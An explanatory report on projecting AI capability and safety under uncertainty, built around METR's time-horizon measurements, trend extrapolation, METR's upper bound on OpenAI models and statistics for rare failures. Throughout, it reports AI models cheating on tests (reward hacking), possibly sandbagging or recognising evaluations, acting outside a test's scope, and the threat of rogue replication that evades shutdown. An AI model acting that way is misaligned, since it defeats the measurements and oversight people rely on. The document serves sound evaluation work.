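# Reporting projected AI capability and safety under uncertainty

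## What is a projection of AI performance, and what can make it wrong?

A projection of AI performance is a statement about what an AI system will be able to do, or how safely it will behave, if the stated assumptions hold. AI developers make projections when they plan a model, seek investment or argue that a system is safe enough to release. Governments and outside evaluators rely on projections because they have to prepare rules and security measures before the model exists. The figures used in a projection come mostly from tests of earlier models.

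Many of those figures come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR measures or estimates how long skilled people take to do about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research. It then gives models the same tasks and fits a curve that relates success to task length. A model with a time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, though it usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

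### Measurements, projections, forecasts, scenarios and upper bounds

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This is a measurement, which describes how an existing model performed under test conditions. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so if that pace held, the best model at the end of 2026 would reach somewhat less than 20 hours. This is a projection. Cotra suspected that the pace had quickened, and her median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. This is a forecast, which states what will happen, ideally with a probability, in a form that somebody can later score.

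Projections and forecasts fail in different ways. If progress had slowed in 2026, the 20-hour figure would still have followed correctly from its assumption, but Cotra's forecast would have scored worse. Climate scientists make the same distinction. *Climate projection*, a glossary entry from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the UN climate panel's definition, under which a projection depends on assumptions about emissions and technology "that may or may not be realized". This dependence on assumptions can be useful. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change the odds. They recommend asking how the outlook changes under different decisions.

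A scenario describes a course of events, with or without a probability, and planners use it to explore consequences. "By 2030 AI systems do the work of remote employees, after AI tools have sped up AI research" is a scenario. The UK Government Office for Science published a set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, for stress-testing policy and warned that they are not predictions.

An upper bound is a claim that performance will stay below a stated level whatever anyone tries within the conditions covered, for example, "no user will get this model to complete half of all six-hour software tasks." A single counterexample disproves it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, says it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task, because results depend heavily on the choice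 of test questions and the wording of the prompt.

### Claims about capability and claims about safety

Capability is what a model can do. Safety performance is how often, and how badly, a system fails or causes harm under stated conditions of use. The two require different evidence. A single demonstration can establish that a model can break into a computer network. Establishing that it will not do so in use requires ruling out the behavior in situations that no test has covered. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that average scores suit capability but mislead about safety, because when a model passes 99.9% of cases, the safety claim depends on the remaining 0.1%.

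A projection depends as much on the conditions of use as on the number of incidents counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the test's intended scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs (21%). The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35% (Wilson's method, treating the runs as independent). But the testers had switched internet access on and the cyber safeguards off, so neither the 21% nor the interval is an estimate of how often a model with safeguards does the same.

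A model that nobody has used yet has no record of failures, so developers often argue from its capability instead. If the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its behaviour matters less. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, but cited further evidence that the model could not do such research in key domains. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted a later claim of low risk as their best guess, again mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

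When applied to a future model, the argument depends on a projection that capability will stay below some level. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves out of human control. METR later estimated the time horizon of its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged this to be on trend and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. The reasoning would not have held for a successor well above the trend, even one that behaved no worse in tests.

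### Four sources of error

Projections can be wrong because of sampling error in the tests, the choice of statistical model, unverified premises, or breaks in the trend. The confidence intervals that evaluators usually calculate cover only the sampling error.

**Chance in the sample of tests.** A confidence interval is a range calculated from data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. METR gets its intervals by resampling. A program repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing suite, with some tasks appearing more than once and others dropping out, and refits the curve each time. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours and the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks that were too long for the model to complete, so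 a handful of them could swing the result. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, and the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Resampling also can't account for kinds of task that are missing from the suite, because it only reuses the tasks already there.

**The choice of statistical model.** METR's curve has a fixed shape, which makes it very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When the March note altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a better result than it actually achieved, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves lowered the estimate by up to 35%. These shifts mostly stayed inside the interval, but only because the interval was so wide. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026)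 used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time it takes a human, and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a tenfold gain on METR's chart.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added that uncertainty to the calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the slope of the trend is more reliable than any single model's score.

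**Unverified premises.** Test results carry over to real use only if the testers got the best out of the model, the model behaved in the test as it does elsewhere, and the work resembles the test. Any of these premises can fail. Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget, may fall short. For example, Bengio and colleagues recall that models improved abruptly at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

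The gap between tests and real-world use is easier to see. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether the model succeeded. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

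Data from inside companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the success rate of its agents in October 2026 at 46% on real research tasks of two to four hours. Eight months earlier, Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% success rate on tasks of about 12 hours in METR's suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such company data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. The OpenAI and METR results are only loosely comparable, because they involve different models and different methods of estimating task length. Still, a confidence interval around a benchmark score would not have revealed a gap like this one, and running more tests of the same kind would only narrow the interval.

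A **trend break** is a change in the rate of progress that past data would not have predicted. For example, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate. If that estimate is right, a one-year projection from the older scores would have predicted only about half of the actual gains.

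The size of a break in a trend is hard to estimate even after it has happened. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate, based on benchmark scores, that the models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method can move the estimate outside that interval. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* relays an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump from a much larger training run and arrives at 1.4. METR also gave weight to other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders cannot settle the matter from the public report.

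The possibility of further breaks is a large part of why nobody can say with confidence where AI will stand in 2030. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if the pace up to early 2026 continues, AI systems will by then complete well-specified software tasks that take people several days. They find no hard limit on computing power before 2030. Investors may nonetheless lose patience, data or energy may run short, and AI that helps with AI research may speed everything up. Their report therefore presents four scenarios from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation:

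- Progress stalls, and AI systems do tasks of some hours but stay unreliable and need close human support.
- Progress slows, and they become useful assistants that still learn new skills poorly.
- Progress continues, and they handle many month-long professional tasks on a computer under high-level direction.
- Progress accelerates, and they match or surpass people across cognitive work.

The report, published in February 2026, treats all four as plausible and finds little agreement among experts on which is most likely. The continued exponential gains in METR's November update are evidence against an early stall.

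### Which direction is bad news?

Analysts usually start from a base case, the result under the assumptions they think most likely. They then do a sensitivity analysis, in which they substitute a degraded assumption (one less favourable to the claim being made) and recalculate to see how much the result changes. Whether a change is favourable depends on the claim. For example, higher capability supports the claim that a model will do the job but undermines the claim that it is too weak to be dangerous.

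| Assumption | Degraded for "too weak to be dangerous" | Degraded for "will do the job" |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Elicitation | Users find abilities that the testers missed | Users get less out of the model than the testers did |
| Field conditions | Attackers have better tools and more attempts | Real work is messier than the test tasks |
| Pace of progress | Faster than the trend | Slower than the trend |

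An analyst who picks the low end of a range of capability estimates is being conservative for a customer who needs the system to perform well, but may understate the danger in a safety assessment. Most of the alternative models in METR's March note lower the time horizons of recent systems, which should worry the customer. Someone checking a safety claim should look harder at changes that raise the horizons, such as ErnestScribbler's finding that accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 30 hours (an invented figure). Then 30 hours is the break-even point, the value at which a conclusion that the model is safe stops holding. The base case for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which is below that point, but the top of its interval is far above it. Some safety arguments are vulnerable to errors in both directions. For example,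 an argument that relies on one AI system monitoring another weakens if the monitored system is stronger than expected or if the monitor is weaker.

### Testing a sentence

Take an invented sentence from a developer: "Our next model will remain low risk." It has the form of a forecast, but it has no date or probability, and it names no assumptions that would make it a projection. To test it, a reader would need to know:

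- Which model the sentence covers, and whether it includes versions that the company uses internally and never releases.
- Which harm it is about. A low risk from automated research implies nothing about cyberattacks.
- What "low" means, preferably as a number. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade report, notes that Anthropic's rating for misalignment, behaviour contrary to human intentions, went from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. Both words sound reassuring, and the second marks an increase.
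- Under what conditions of use the claim holds: who has access, with which tools, and with which safeguards switched on.
- Whether the low risk comes from weak capability, from safeguards or from the model's good behaviour.
- If it comes from weak capability, what level the developer projects, at what level the danger begins, and how much faster than expected progress would have to be to close the gap.
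- How hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and whether the model could tell that it was in a test.
- Who established that the current model is low risk, since "remain" takes that for granted, and what they were allowed to see.
- What observation, by what date, would lead the developer to withdraw the sentence.

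## How is future capability calculated from past results?

Analysts project capability by scoring a series of models on one scale, estimating how fast the scores have risen, and extending that trend. METR designed its time horizon metric with this use in mind.

### From test results to a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which used a suite of 170 tasks. In the shortest, the model picks the file most likely to contain a password, which takes a person a few seconds. The longest are software and machine-learning projects that take a person eight hours or more.

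The researchers first timed people on the tasks. For the longer tasks, they hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years' experience, recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for speed. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. Task lengths would be about 25% greater with the ordinary mean, according to METR's January note on the limits of time horizons. The researchers had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

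Kwa and colleagues timed people who were new to the material. When the researchers tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour time horizon therefore means two hours of work by a competent newcomer.

Each model then attempts the same tasks several times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and shows it the results. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task produces a graded score, an attempt passes only if it meets the human standard, so getting most of the way there counts as a fail.

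The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures of each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human. The fitting program sets h and β separately for each model so that the curve matches that model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, the formula gives the S-shaped logistic curve that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes.

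The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate p. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in the first bracket is 1/4. OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then predicts that the model succeeds on about 88% of 15-minute tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks.

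A model with a 50% success rate falls somewhere between passing half of the tasks every time and passing every task half of the time. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

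The 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers. A change in results on hard tasks therefore also moves the part of the curve that describes easy tasks. Evaluators cannot currently estimate horizons for higher success rates. According to METR's note, estimating a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, almost none of them faulty.

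METR calculates the confidence interval by resampling at three levels. Its tasks come in families of similar problems, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore draws families at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in their trend. Drawing tasks without regard to family would treat ten crosswords as ten independent pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow.

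### Extending the trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this chart means that the horizon doubles at a steady rate. They found a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days.

That interval is proportionally much narrower than the interval around any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same time can differ widely in difficulty for a model. A sample that happens to contain tasks that are easy for models raises all their horizons together, so the line moves up but its slope barely changes.

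If H0 is the horizon today and d is the doubling time, the projected horizon after a time t is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 2.7 hours and a 95% interval from 1.25 to 5.83 hours. METR considered two rates of progress at the time: the long-run doubling time of seven months and a more recent one of about four. The formula gives these projections for OpenAI's best model five months later, in April 2026:

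| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 hours (bottom of the interval) | 2.1 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 2.7 hours (central estimate) | 4.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 5.83 hours (top of the interval) | 9.6 hours | 13.9 hours |

Over five months, switching from the slower rate to the faster one multiplies the projection by 1.45, while moving from the central estimate of the model's current capability to the top of the interval multiplies it by 2.2. The starting point therefore affects the projection more than the rate of progress does. The effect of the rate grows with time, however, and exceeds that of the starting point after about ten months.

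Over several years, the projected date depends mostly on the assumed doubling time. In early 2025, the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested had a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon has to double 7.4 times to reach one working month, which they put at 167 hours. It would reach that length around the middle of 2029 if it doubles every seven months, and in the second half of 2027 if it doubles every four. They projected late 2028 to early 2031 from the long-run trend.

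The doubling time depends on which models and tasks go into the calculation. In January 2026, METR replaced its task suite with a new set of 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. METR attributed this change mainly to the choice of tasks, because the new suite lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones. For models released since 2024, the doubling time on the new suite was 89 days.

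Steady doubling is an assumption. METR found that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than straight-line growth or a curve that accelerates towards infinity, but this doesn't show that the doubling will continue.

### METR's bound on OpenAI's models

METR used this method to support a claim about safety in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published on 19 November 2025. METR wanted to know whether models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months could become dangerous by automating AI research or through "rogue replication". It defined automating AI research as making researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion. In rogue replication, an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people, maintains them and evades shutdown. METR regarded both as steps towards an AI takeover. It did not assess misuse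 of the model, or whether the model's goals matched human intentions.

In its earlier report on GPT-5, METR limited the further development it assessed to gains no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. This made the argument partly circular, because it assumed a limit on the capability METR was trying to predict. In the November report, METR defined further development by a period of calendar time instead.

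GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes three months earlier. METR called the new model's 2 hours 42 minutes on trend because it lay between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trend lines. METR then projected an upper bound in three steps:

1. It resampled the results of OpenAI's models over the past years. Each sample yielded both a growth rate and a starting horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
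2. It extended each sample into the future at that sample's growth rate, as if the model had existed 60 days before its release. This allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models in internal use before the public saw them.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded.

The joint resampling in the first step keeps each growth rate with its own starting point. The table above pairs the highest starting point with the fastest rate, even if no single sample of tasks would produce both. The backdating in the second step, by contrast, raises projections. Sixty days of extra growth adds about 20% if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 40% if it doubles every four.

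The result was a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most of the many ways to extrapolate would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its ceiling. The ceiling was a judgement, informed by confidential information from OpenAI, and METR attached no probability to it. The figure of 13 hours 25 minutes is a 97.5th percentile, which reflects chance in the sample of tasks and attempts and assumes that the trend continues. It does not mean that the true horizon had a 97.5% chance of staying below that figure.

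METR explicitly excluded trend breaks from its bound. An exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could invalidate the bound, and METR did not estimate how likely either was. It also noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

### From a benchmark to a danger

To judge danger from a horizon below 20 hours, we need to know what a model with that horizon could do in the world. METR began with examples. Even at the 20-hour limit, a model would fail more than half the time on software projects that take an expert longer than that, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

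METR argued that such a model could not make researchers ten times faster, because they would have to check all its code. In at least some areas, checking and correcting AI-written code takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it by hand. A tenfold gain would require a model reliable enough to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams would be working against the model.

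The argument also relied on the observation that models do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. METR noted that models that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Later data from OpenAI support this. In March 2026, its agents succeeded on an estimated 23% of real research tasks of two to four hours, when its models had benchmark horizons of around six hours.

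METR weakened this step by not saying at what horizon either danger would begin. It said only that 20 hours was below the level it considered necessary, so a reader cannot work out how large the gap was or what measurement would have led METR to change its conclusion.

### Assurances and checks

METR could not establish some of its premises by testing, so it sent OpenAI a list of questions. METR published a summary of the answers, said it had not independently verified them, and assumed for the assessment that they were true.

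| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead the evaluation | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not far better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI saw no particular reason to think GPT-5's written reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
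| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |
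| The assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

Outsiders can't assess the last answer, because they don't know what the information was. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and said it changed no conclusions as a result. It also warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

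An error in these premises would also affect the bound, because the projection is proportional to its starting point. The 20-hour ceiling was about 1.5 times the calculated worst case, so it would still hold if the true starting horizon were up to about 1.5 times the estimate and the growth rate stayed the same.

METR ran several checks for an underestimate of that kind:

- **Cheating.** Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and METR's staff confirmed 14 and marked them as failures. With the cheating counted as success, the horizon would have been 3 hours 50 minutes.
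- **Faulty tasks.** Seven tasks turned out to be ambiguous or to need tools that the model lacked. Without them, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had looked for faults only in tasks that the model failed, so this correction could only push the figure up. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion.
- **Other scaffolds.** OpenAI's own Codex scaffold gave a horizon of less than an hour, well below the result with METR's.
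- **Deliberate underperformance.** In 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, METR found no sign of it. METR called this evidence weak, since the model could probably tell that it was in a test.

Either of the first two corrections stays within the factor of 1.5 on its own, but the two combined exceed it. With the cheating counted as success and the faulty tasks removed, METR obtained a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, and wrote that this "still seems far from concerning". That horizon is almost twice the original estimate, and raising the worst case in the same proportion would bring it to about 26 hours, above the ceiling. This test is harsh, since METR considered the cheating unambiguous, and it doesn't establish whether 26 hours would be dangerous. It shows that the 20-hour figure depended on how METR scored a handful of attempts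 and tasks.

### Did the bound hold?

METR measured three more OpenAI models during the six months, adding GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its page in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in April. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a 12-hour result as twice as long as GPT-5.2's, which implies a horizon of about six hours for GPT-5.2. An AI-generated news item under the byline Smith puts GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours. GPT-5.3-Codex was below 16 hours, because the first model to pass that mark was an Anthropic model in May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

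By METR's standard scoring, all three models stayed under the 20-hour ceiling, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were below half of the 13-hour worst case. This result is slightly stronger because METR calculated the bound on the old task suite but measured the later models on the new one, where recent models tended to score higher. GPT-5's horizon, for example, was 55% longer on the new suite.

The results don't show which growth rate was right. On the old scale, six hours is close to the 6.4 hours projected with a four-month doubling time. But if the new suite would also have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's starting horizon by 55%, a seven-month doubling time gives almost seven hours, which fits about equally well.

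Scoring affects the bound more. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.4's horizon rises from 5.7 to about 13 hours according to Smith, which accounts for nearly all of the worst case. One reason to take the higher figure seriously in a safety assessment is that a model that finds an unintended way around an obstacle has still shown some ability. METR doesn't count cheating as success, on the grounds that exploiting a faulty test doesn't demonstrate the skill the task is meant to measure.

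The check also covered only part of what METR had tried to bound. The bound applied to anything OpenAI might develop, including models in internal use, but METR's page covers only public models. In May 2026, the page also had no estimate for GPT-5.5, a recent public model.

The next OpenAI model that METR reported on was GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, five weeks after the six months had ended. If METR's 60-day allowance for internal use applies here too, OpenAI already had a model this capable in late April. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. It obtained three very different horizons from one set of results:

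| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard figure is below the worst case for April, and the other two are far above the ceiling, but METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. The bound thus held for the OpenAI models that METR could measure with some confidence during the period. Nobody can tell from these tests whether it held for OpenAI's most capable model at the end of the period.

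METR had calculated the growth rate and the bound for OpenAI's models alone, so results from Anthropic's models do not count against the bound. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached at least 16 hours. If applied to the whole industry, the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes would therefore have been wrong within weeks of the projected date.

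### Saturation of the task suite

A test suite is saturated when the best models pass nearly every task in it. The fitted curve locates a model's horizon between the tasks it mostly passes and the tasks it mostly fails. As the failures disappear, the data still provide a lower bound on the horizon but no longer provide an upper bound. Lee points out that this makes it hard to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

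METR's suite was already close to this point when METR published the bound. To estimate the longest horizon the suite could measure, METR scored an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR noted that this overstates what any real agent could do, since it uses the luckiest result on each task. Even this overestimate is below 20 hours, so a model would have had to improve on the best results so far before the suite could show that it had exceeded the ceiling.

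The new suite in January raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. According to METR, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR put a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

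The suite is least precise where precision matters most for checking an upper bound. It could not have reliably distinguished a model above the bound, with a true horizon of 25 hours, from one below it, at 17 hours. GPT-5.4's horizon of 5.7 hours is well within the range the suite can measure, so the result is evidence that the bound held under standard scoring.

Saturation also magnifies the effect of scoring decisions. Counting cheating as success multiplied the horizon by 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR excluded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, several of the most informative long tasks had no data, so the interval stretched to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

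Without a usable measurement, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgement may well be reasonable, but it is a weak check on a projection because the projection relied on the same trend.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to build and to time. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. According to METR's January note, one of its researchers has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Cotra, who works at METR, doubted in early 2026 that her colleagues could create enough new, similar tasks to measure the best models' horizons through the end of the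 year. She noted that AI agents had already completed some very well-specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

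## How can safety be projected when failures are rare?

METR can fit a curve to its results because every model fails some of the tasks. A safety test of a well-behaved model may produce no failures, so there is no curve to fit. Analysts can still calculate how high the failure rate might be, extrapolate from the cases that came closest to failing, or break a harm into steps and estimate each one.

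### A test with no failures

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its uses. A single trial then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

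p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 100 clean trials it gives a bound of 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials cannot rule out 300 per million at the 95% level. One failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 470 per million.

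The upper bound on the failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of trials, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses requires three million clean trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if a harm is rare enough compared with the largest feasible number of trials, a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. This limit depends on what counts as a harm, because a stricter grader that also flags borderline answers raises the measured rate, sometimes enough to make it testable.

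### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that graders notice every failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives similar bounds for AI agents and warns that people may misuse such results as unconditional safety claims, even though audits do not test the results' assumptions.

Trials are often not independent, because evaluators run the same prompt many times. Suppose the 10,000 trials were 100 prompts run 100 times each. If a prompt always gave the same result, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3%. Usually the results for one prompt are only partly correlated. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a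 correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 trials count as about 920 independent trials, and the bound is about 0.33%.

Published results can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reports and found one result that came from repeated runs of a single task. It also notes that a reported 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the developer gives the number of trials and explains the rounding. If a developer rounds to whole percentages, a reported 0% over 10,000 trials could include as many as 49 failures. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 6,200 in a million, roughly twenty times the bound for a test with no failures.

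The test also has to resemble real use. If it leaves out 1% of real use, such as very long conversations, its results can't show how high the failure rate is there. A rate of 10% in those uses would add 1,000 failures per million uses overall. Even small changes in wording can change the failure rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the small open model Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst of 25 paraphrases.

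Finally, graders miss some failures. If they catch a share d of all failures, the bound becomes 3/(d × n), so it doubles when they miss half. The share they catch may shrink as models improve, since a capable misaligned model could produce harmful output that an AI grader does not recognise.

| Conditions of the 10,000 clean trials | Upper bound per million uses |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 300 |
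| 100 prompts run 100 times each, correlation 0.1 | 3,300 |
| 100 prompts run 100 times each, identical results | 30,000 |
| Test omits 1% of real use, where 10% of uses fail | 1,300 |
| Graders miss half of the failures | 600 |
| Graders miss nine in ten failures | 3,000 |
| Correlation of 0.1, omitted uses and half of failures missed | 7,500 |

Developers can estimate the correlation from the test data if the data include some failures, and they can measure their graders against known examples. The 10% is a guess about uses that nobody tested, so the rows that include it are not true confidence bounds.

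### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures can contain more information than the rule of three uses. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took one response per request, but 74% harmfully at least once when they took 10,000. Many of the requests that looked safe had a small but measurable chance of failure.

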